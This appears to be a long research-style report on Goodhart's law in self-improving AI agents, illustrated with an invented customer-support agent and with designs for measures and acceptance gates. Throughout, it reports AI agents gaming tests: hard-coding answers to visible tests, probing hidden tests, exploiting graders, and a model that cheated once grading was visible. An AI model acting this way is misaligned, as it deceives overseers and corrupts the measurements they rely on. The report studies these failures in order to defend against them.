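In these calculations, the operator picks from a fixed pool of candidates. A training algorithm instead changes one policy step by step, and the true reward can rise for a while before it falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

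Suppose the support agent's replies are limited to 150 words. A useful instruction takes 100 words and a reassuring remark takes 50. The judge gives one point for each, but only the instructions help the customer. The agent starts with an empty reply and fills it with one instruction and one remark, which raises the score from 0 to 2 and the true value from 0 to 1. It can now raise its score only by replacing the instruction with two more reassuring remarks. The score rises to 3 and the true value falls back to 0.

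In the general version, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase in a fixed direction, and θ is the angle between them. If θ is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But when the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along the face to keep raising the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

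Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation grew stronger. A fall was less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. The percentage is weak evidence of how often a support agent would decline, because these worlds are far simpler than a language-model agent and the proxies were random blends rather than designed scores.

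The geometry also yields a rule for stopping early. If the operator believes that the angle is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance).

In the invented case, the first stretch gains 2 points over a distance of √2, or 1.41 points per unit, which is the steepest rate possible. The second stretch would gain 1 point over a distance of √5, or 0.45 per unit. The angle between the judge's preferences and the customer's is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1.00. The second stretch falls below this threshold, so training stops when the agent gives one instruction and one reassurance, where the true value is highest. But if an operator trusted the judge too much and assumed an angle of 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37. The second stretch would then exceed it, and training would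 continue until the instruction was gone.

In the experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle might begin to fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They suggest estimating the angle from resource-intensive evaluations of the true reward, so an operator who uses early stopping still has to measure outcomes.

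### Early curves for reward models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from a 2022 paper by Gao and co-authors. They studied reward models, which are language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers so that they can score new answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them.

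They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the weights to raise the proxy's score. To measure how far either method had moved the model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimised and original models give to the same answers. With d for its square root, the gold scores fitted two curves:

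best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d, its square root, is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 well.

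Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had roughly the same effect as stopping sooner and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the curves, because with such errors the true gain always rises with the proxy score. Some of the proxies' errors must have been of another kind.

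These models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model was only a substitute for people. Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond these models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as its gold standard, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model.

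The 2022 paper couldn't give a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, now propose one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. The learner sees M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. Whatever method it uses, its expected gain can't exceed

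σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation raises the limit only while K is below the logarithm. Beyond that point the data set the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Because the data's limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra data raises it surprisingly little. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

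The limit assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers would turn out to be good. An operator who keeps collecting outcomes on the changes the loop makes does not meet that assumption and could do better. The result therefore applies most directly to a judge the operator trains once and never updates.

### Measurements on agents that improve code

Several recent studies measure the gap for agents rather than for single answers. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent designs. The agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve its performance and could see its results on a public set of evaluations. The researchers then ran the code on a withheld set that represented the real task.

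On KernelBench, where the aim is to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public score without any improvement on the withheld set. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the share was 46.8%. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100 steps.

This is fairly direct evidence that repeated selection makes a fixed score less reliable, though it includes cases where the real result merely stayed the same. The study also had agents criticise their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the public score. On KernelBench, this cut the share by about 17 to 19 points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it did not consistently reduce the share, and in some settings it made matters worse.

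*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines larger programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a system from a written specification. The systems range from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see and run tests of individual features, but hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets.

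All the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines. It was 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

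One agent asked for a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Many other failures look more like ordinary bad engineering, with features that work alone but don't share data correctly. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. This fits the broad sense of proxy gaming, but the gap doesn't measure how often an agent set out to beat the tests, because an honest but mediocre programmer would produce one too.

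The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on. The researchers compared three ways of organising the search, one of which always kept the version with the best visible score. This method produced the largest gap with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but with the open-source agent OpenCode it did better than a search that explored several branches. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

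Results are more mixed for agents that modify themselves. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave three self-improvement methods a series of tasks drawn from six games. ACE writes a playbook of lessons, AHE changes the agent's prompt and tools, and the hyperagent design can rewrite its own improvement routine. The model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers tested each of the 18 combinations of method and game on tasks increasingly unlike those it had learned from.

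| Tasks used for the test | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent had already met | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| A different game needing similar abilities | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The second row is good evidence that selection on a fixed score can produce real gains, some of them large. On new tasks in the game Combat, AHE raised its score from 0.674 to 1.427. But gains on new tasks didn't always extend to harder tasks or other games. In MC, AHE improved from 0.505 to 0.720 on new tasks at the original difficulty but fell from 1.000 to 0.600 on harder ones. All three methods carried gains from the game Hero over to Sweepmine, but their scores fell when the transfer was in the opposite direction.

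Two of the games had only five test tasks each, so any single result from them could easily be due to chance. A game's score is also much closer to the game's real goal than a judge's mark is to whether a parcel problem was solved. Xu and colleagues therefore test mainly whether an agent has learned too narrowly, and their results would probably look worse if the score rewarded the wrong thing.

### When cheating counts as success

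An external score can also be badly wrong if the scorer doesn't recognise cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

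METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A self-improving loop would have to decide automatically every night how to score cheating attempts, and if it counted undetected cheats as successes, it would select for versions that cheat more.

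An agent that learns to exploit one score may also behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic examined this in August 2026 by training a version of its Claude model on the worst training tasks it could find, where cheating was often the way to succeed. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, then cheated on many other graded tasks and attacked its surroundings in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July.

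On safety tests without visible grading, however, it did no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet. But when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do the things it had otherwise refused.

The blog contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave immorally in general. The blog describes the narrower effect as potentially very good news for ordinary users, if it holds more widely. It is less reassuring for a self-improving loop, where a grader scores every candidate. A support agent with this habit might treat customers decently in normal use and still exploit the judge each night, so the operator couldn't take good behaviour in ordinary chats as evidence that the scores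 were accurate. The habit in this study came from training the weights, so an agent that edits only its prompt and skills might not acquire it in the same way.

### Selecting less, or not at all

An operator could reduce the problem by selecting from fewer candidates. In the best-of-n table, cutting the number from 100 to 25 lowers the expected gain from 1.77 to 1.39 if the errors are normally distributed, but raises it from 0.65 to 1.08 if the judge has the rare flaw. The best number depends on how common the flaw is, which an operator can learn only by checking high-scoring candidates against real outcomes. Averaging several scores could also shrink the error, provided they don't all share the same errors.

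A more radical approach is to let the agent improve without any score from the tasks it will eventually perform. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) does this with a coding agent derived from the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each round, the agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including its reasoning, code changes and any errors. It then edits its own instructions, tools and control logic, and the edited version carries out the next round. The agent can run local checks, such as testing whether a new tool works, but it sees no benchmark tasks or results.

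The researchers ran two lineages of agents in parallel for ten generations. They told one to look for missing abilities and the other to get better at changing course after a failure. Each lineage could read the other's latest record. The researchers kept the last agent in each lineage regardless of its quality, and tested it only then. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with two families of models.

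| Benchmark and model family | Initial agent | Abilities line | Changing-course line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek-V4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek-V4 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

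The average of the two lines beat the initial agent in all six rows. The largest gain, 11.2 points on Terminal-Bench, is the best of twelve results, so it probably overstates the method's benefit, for the same reason that the best of 100 candidates overstates its own gain. The mean gain over all twelve, about 4.5 points, is a fairer summary. It is still uncertain because the benchmarks had between 60 and 120 tasks each, and a five-point gain on the smallest is only three tasks.

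Yang and colleagues also compared their method, SelfSearch, with two searches that used benchmark scores to guide ten revisions. SelfSearch did about as well on tasks that had not guided those searches, and its search cost between 13% and 53% less. However, the guided searches scored each candidate on only ten tasks, so their scores were very noisy. The comparison suggests that a noisy score from a small set of tasks adds little to a search, but it does not show whether a larger set would have helped more.

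How well the method works may also depend on the kind of work. An agent that edits its own code practises reading unfamiliar programs, finding faults and checking repairs, which are the skills these coding benchmarks measure. Editing code gives the support agent no comparable practice in helping a customer whose parcel is missing.

Without the score, the system also has no way to reject a bad version. With DeepSeek's models, the line of agents that looked for missing abilities ended up slightly worse than the initial agent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which the researchers found only by measuring it afterwards. An operator who used SelfSearch for the support agent would still have to compare how many problems the final and current versions resolve before letting the final one talk to customers.

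## Choosing several outcome measures whose errors are independent

Any single measure of whether the support agent is improving can be wrong. A second measure helps if it catches the bad changes that the first one misses.

### What independence requires

Two good measures will usually agree, because both should rise when the agent gets better. Independence concerns their errors. Considering only changes that make the agent worse, the errors of measures A and B are independent if

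P(A and B both pass the change) = P(A passes it) × P(B passes it).

If the errors of measures A and B are independent, a bad change that wrongly passes A is no more likely than other bad changes to pass B. The same should hold for good changes that the measures wrongly reject.

An operator rarely has enough known bad changes to check this equation well, and has to look instead for causes that could make two measures fail together. Four precautions remove many of them:

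- **Different data.** The measures draw on separate records, such as chat transcripts and bank payments.
- **Different graders.** A customer, an accountant and a language model are unlikely to have the same tastes.
- **Different causes of error.** A count of renewed contacts and a customer survey use different data, but both can miss customers who have given up.
- **No write access.** The agent can't edit a measure, its records or the choice of cases that it covers.

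Two language models from different companies that read the same transcript meet only some of the conditions on this list. Both would probably give a high mark to a chat containing a promise of a replacement that is never shipped.

The rule about write access needs some interpretation, because an agent that issues refunds changes the payment records. This is harmless if the agent can add a refund to the records only by paying one. A box marked "resolved" is not a safe measure if the agent can tick it without resolving anything.

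### Three checks and a shared blind spot

If three checks each pass 20% of bad changes and their errors are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of bad changes will pass all three.

Now suppose that 15% of bad changes have a feature that fools every check. Each check still passes 20% of bad changes overall, so it passes 5 of the remaining 85 in every hundred, or 5.9% of them. If the errors on those are independent, the share that gets past all three checks is

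0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.1502.

The blind spot accounts for almost all of this 15%, and a tenth check with the same blind spot would barely reduce it.

More checks also block more good changes. If each of three checks independently rejects 10% of good changes, only 0.9³ = 72.9% pass all three, and about 27% are wrongly rejected. The table applies these rates to 100 drafts, 40 good and 60 bad.

| Gate | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Bad share of all accepted |
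|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 36.0 | 12.0 | 25% |
| Three checks, independent errors | 29.2 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Three checks, shared blind spot | 29.2 | 9.0 | 24% |

With the blind spot, using three vetoes instead of one check leaves almost the same mix of good and bad changes among those accepted, and rejects about seven more good ones. The mix may also get worse over time if the agent copies its accepted changes.

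### How often different language models make the same mistakes

Panels of language models fall well short of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

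k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges with similar individual error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers.

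A third of the sentence pairs came from those people disagreed about most, so some of the answers counted as errors were defensible minority opinions. But Kohli also found an effective panel size of 2.0 on a more ordinary task, choosing the better of two answers.

Stronger models don't seem to solve the problem of correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth 1.41 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider group that included three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

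Adding weaker models to a panel of judges can lower its accuracy even if their errors are independent, because they are wrong more often. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective panel size from 1.88 to 3.83. But the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

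Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The average correlation can mislead too, since it sometimes fell while majority decisions became less reliable when a smaller group of judges shared a weakness. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share.

The support agent's operator could test for independence using past changes that turned out to be harmful. If two measures each passed 10 of 50 such changes and their errors were independent, about two changes would have passed both. Eight in common would point to a shared cause. This test can only reveal blind spots that affected the scoring of an earlier change.

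An optimiser may find other errors that the measures share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model on the combined score of several language-model evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

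### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Researchers had already tried a similar defence for reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" model in place of human judges, as Gao and co-authors had done. They trained five smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, with a different random seed for each, and compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R₅:

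- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

The researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people, then had the ensemble pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. As the number of answers grew, the gold score eventually fell under the mean but not under the two cautious rules. All three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 75%. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

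*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from real people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. It compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarising task, a single scorer and both kinds of ensemble each picked the best of many summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the original model's 85.3% of the time with the single scorer, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining.

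Even the more varied ensemble had shared errors that reinforcement learning exploited. About half of a chat assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. All the ensemble's members scored these features highly, so their scores did not reveal the problem. The members had learned from the same preference data, so pretraining them separately removed only one of their shared causes of error.

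The two studies also disagree about the best rule. Coste and colleagues favoured the cautious rules, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score was generally worse and that the mean was usually the best or close to it. The two rules may suit different errors, which would help explain the disagreement. Using the lowest score protects against a large mistake by one member, whereas the mean reduces small random mistakes in all of them. Neither rule helps when every member is wrong in the same way.

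Later work has mostly made ensembles more efficient or more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one large model among several scoring heads, average the models' weights, or send answers to specialised parts of a model. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) still considers ensembles insufficient by themselves, citing the 2023 result. All these designs score only the text of an answer, so they would also fail to catch an answer that claims a refund nobody paid.

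### Four ways to combine measures

The rule for combining measures determines which of their errors affect the combined result. Theory is of limited help in choosing this rule. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies may weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave the design of such a rule to future work.

| Rule | What it lets through | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A large gain on one measure that hides losses on others | Changes whose total score falls |
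| Worst score | Bad changes that fool every measure | Good changes with one unlucky score |
| Veto by any measure | Bad changes that fool every measure | Good changes that any one measure wrongly rejects |
| One target plus limits on the others | Small losses on the other measures | Changes that don't raise the target or that break a limit |

The candidate that ends every chat with a warm assurance raises the judge's score by half a point and lowers the resolution rate by three percentage points. If the operator counts each judge point as 10 and each percentage point of resolutions as 1, the weighted sum rises by 5 − 3 = 2, and the operator accepts the harmful candidate. The other rules would reject it if the resolution rate were the target or had a tight enough limit.

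A weighted sum is still the best of these rules at reducing ordinary random error. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 candidates, one judge gave an expected true gain of 1.77. Averaging three judges raises this to 2.17 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.92 if their errors have the 0.56 correlation found among GPT, Claude and Grok. Averaging gives little protection against the rare flaw worth 20 to 1,000 points. Even if the flaw raises only one of the three judges' scores, it adds about 7 to 333 points to the average, enough to beat almost any candidate without the flaw.

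Taking the lowest score keeps an output from scoring well when its flaw fools only one judge, but it uses the evidence less efficiently than averaging does. With three independent judges whose errors each have variance 1, the lowest score has an error variance of 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the mean. The scores must also be on a common scale, which is hard to arrange when one is a mark out of ten and another is a sum of money. A veto avoids this by giving each measure its own threshold in its own units.

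Companies that run online experiments often use the fourth rule. They show two versions of a website to randomly selected users and name one target metric, such as completed purchases, that the new version should raise. Other metrics, called guardrail metrics, need only stay within limits the company sets beforehand. For example, a guardrail on loading time would stop a version that increases purchases but makes the site much slower.

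The limits should allow for small measured falls. If each guardrail must show no fall, a harmless change will fail it half the time by chance, and three independent guardrails will reject 87.5% of harmless changes. Allowing a fall of two standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the random error in the comparison) cuts the rejection rate to 2.3% for each guardrail and about 7% for all three. However, a change whose true harm equals the allowance will pass that guardrail half the time. Small losses can also accumulate. Twenty accepted changes that each lower a measure by half a point lower it by ten points in total, so the operator should compare candidates with an old, fixed version as well as with the incumbent.

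### Measures near to and far from the outcome

Measures also differ in how many steps separate them from the result people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

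| Measure of activity | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge code into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. New iPhone apps also increased sharply, to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the app marketplaces studied.

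Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and prepare releases. They can't tell whether the new apps were poor or users had not yet discovered them. The estimates are observational, and the figure for releases comes from the minority of developers who had published releases before adopting the tools. Nobody was gaming a metric, but a self-improving coding agent scored on commits would still have recorded far more progress than its users saw.

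For the support agent, the measures might range from replies sent, through the judge's mark, chats closed and problems resolved, to repeat purchases. An agent can send more replies without helping anyone, but it is much harder to make a dissatisfied customer buy again. However, repeat purchases take months to observe and also depend on prices, stock and the season, so the effect of one new line in a prompt would be too small to distinguish from the noise. A sensible target is the measure farthest along this range that can respond to a single change within the time the operator is prepared to wait. Nearer measures are useful for quick screening if they predict the target, which the operator has to test.

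### A practitioner's record of failed evaluations

Measures can also fail for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as faulty software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automatic loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. The paper reports eleven kinds of evaluation failure but lists twelve.

| Source of the failure | What went wrong |
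|---|---|
| The language-model judge | It overrated tidy code with serious defects, treated a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal contract term, failed correct explanations that lacked an expected phrase, and gave a score before working out its reasons |
| The scoring software | It gave unreadable answers a default score, crashed on correct answers in a new format, and failed correct quotations that left out routine wording |
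| The reference answers | An import error reversed some labels, and one case required the agent to report a full stop as a violation |
| The optimisation | Agents read stored answers, a prompt copied the judge's favourite terms, and a judge tuned on 15 sets of code did much worse on the full 54 |

Two of these failures show how a loop can turn a small fault into a harmful change. The import error caused a contract that lacked required tax clauses to be labelled as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but this was scored as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt so that its answers would match the label.

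In the other case, the optimiser was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. Human ratings tended to be closer to 3 than the judge's earlier ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the broken prompt.

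Wahi responded by making the judge's role advisory. Before the judge sees a proposed change, an ordinary program now limits the number of edits and examples, searches for instructions to open files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still asks for the required output format. The judge reads the changes that pass but can't overrule the program's rejections. The system then runs the changed prompt on the test cases and restores the old one if the pass rate falls.

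Over about 50 rounds, these controls recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six of those changes had satisfied both the program and the judge before the test run showed that they made performance worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The tally isn't entirely reliable, because it includes the placeholder prompt, which, according to the paper, the automatic gate accepted and a person later caught.

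A fixed rule that compares pass rates is only as reliable as those rates, and in some of these tests a language model judges whether an answer passes. When the optimiser filled explanations with terms that the judge rewarded, the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent found defects no more accurately than before. A rule that rejects only falling pass rates would accept that change. The judge also misorders severity and compares explanations rigidly, which Wahi lists as problems with no mechanical solution.

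This is one practitioner's record, from systems that used a single family of models. The test sets had 9 to 100 cases, most had fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The record is good evidence that such failures happen in practice, but it can't establish how common they are or how much each control contributed to the improvement.

### Four measures for the support agent

The operator can apply the same principle by using the support agent's judge only to choose which drafts to try with real customers. The operator then uses four other measures to determine whether a draft is an improvement.

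| Measure | Data and grader | How it can mislead | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved | A fixed rule counts cases with no hand-off and no renewed contact by chat, email or phone within seven days | Customers who give up count as resolved | Target, which must rise |
| Solutions confirmed | Staff phone a random sample of customers and ask whether the problem is solved | Some customers are too polite, and others don't answer | May fall by at most 2 points |
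| Promises kept | A program looks for each promised refund or replacement in bank and carrier records | It misses vague promises, and can't tell whether the remedy was the right one | May fall by at most 1 point |
| Cost of remedies | The accounts show spending on refunds, vouchers and replacements per case | A good change may rightly compensate more people | May rise by at most 5% |

The invented results below show what each measure contributes.

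| Version | Judge's mark | Resolved | Confirmed | Promises kept | Cost per case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 7.8 | 64% | 80% | 97% | $4.00 | |
| Ends with a warm assurance | 8.3 | 61% | 79% | 97% | $4.00 | Reject |
| Tells customers to wait ten days before writing again | 7.9 | 70% | 71% | 97% | $3.80 | Reject |
| Refunds every complaint | 8.4 | 73% | 88% | 97% | $9.50 | Reject |
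| Traces the parcel before replying | 7.7 | 67% | 82% | 98% | $4.10 | Accept |

The instruction to wait ten days raises the target metric only by moving complaints outside the seven-day window, which the phone calls reveal. Refunding everyone satisfies customers and fulfils every promise, so only the cost measure rules it out. The judge gave its lowest mark to the one useful change. If the operator had selected changes on that mark alone, the agent would have learned to refund everyone.

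The target and the phone calls can both still miss customers who have given up, so the operator should report unanswered calls separately. If 120 of 200 customers answer and 96 of them say the problem is solved, the confirmed rate is 80%. The true rate for all 200 could be from 48% to 88%, depending on the 80 who didn't answer. A candidate that raises the confirmed rate while fewer customers answer may not have improved anything.

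Limiting what the agent can change matters as much as choosing the measures. If the agent could merge a customer's second chat into the first, repeat contacts would disappear from the log. It also should not be able to close cases, choose which customers staff will phone, or change how payments are classified in the accounts.

Some harms would not show up in any of the four measures. An agent that revealed one customer's address to another might resolve the case cheaply, keep its promises and leave the first customer satisfied. The operator needs a separate test for such privacy breaches before any trial with real customers.

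## The acceptance gate: testing each change against the version in use

Once an operator has chosen the measures, they need a rule for deciding from the results whether to accept each draft. It takes a week to learn from real customers whether a change helped, so it makes sense to test every draft on prepared cases first. For the support agent, these could be several hundred past cases replayed on a copy of the shop's database. One program would play the customer, and another would check whether the agent recorded the right refund or replacement. This is a sealed test if the agent can't read or edit the cases or the scoring.

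Guo and colleagues, who derived the limit on gates that rely on an agent's own evidence, built a gate around such a test. They call the gate the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). "Exogenous" means that the test comes from outside the agent.

### One round of SEAL

The agent still writes its own tests and can use them for debugging, but passing them is no longer enough for a change to enter use. Each round has five steps:

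1. The agent submits a candidate, which consists of a new policy and a new version of its own tests.
2. The system runs basic validity checks and rejects the candidate if it fails them.
3. The system scores the incumbent and the candidate on the sealed test. Call these scores b and c.
4. It accepts the candidate unless c falls below b by more than a set slack, δ.
5. It tells the agent only whether it accepted or rejected the candidate. After a rejection, it keeps the whole old state, including the old version of the agent's tests.

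The acceptance rule is

c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

Here ρ sets the slack as a share of the incumbent's score, and δ_min keeps the slack from vanishing when that score is close to zero. Suppose the incumbent solves 70% of the sealed cases, ρ is 5% and δ_min is one percentage point. The slack is then 3.5 points, so a candidate that solves 67% passes and one that solves 66% fails. The rule lets through neutral changes, some of which may prove useful later, and blocks only those that look clearly worse.

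SEAL depends on four conditions, and each one closes a different route to failure.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The system, not the agent, fixes the test cases and how they run | The agent could choose easy cases |
| The agent can't see the cases or the scores | The agent could tailor its changes to the test |
| The agent receives only "accept" or "reject" | The sealed score could become the agent's new target |
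| A rejected candidate leaves the old state in place | The system would measure a decline but still put the worse version into use |

The third condition limits the leak without stopping it, since even one-word answers reveal a little about the test over many rounds.

### Agents that wrote Atari programs and their own tests

Guo and colleagues tried the gate on agents that write programs to play Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the code, the test results and the earlier feedback, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions hidden from the agent, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move. The final measurement averaged results over 30 complete games.

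Seven models first worked on five games with no gate. These runs produced the 35 programs mentioned earlier, all of which did well on their own tests. The table shows how the 15 that played worse than random were spread across the games.

| Game | Random play | Human player | Best of the seven programs | Programs worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 1 |
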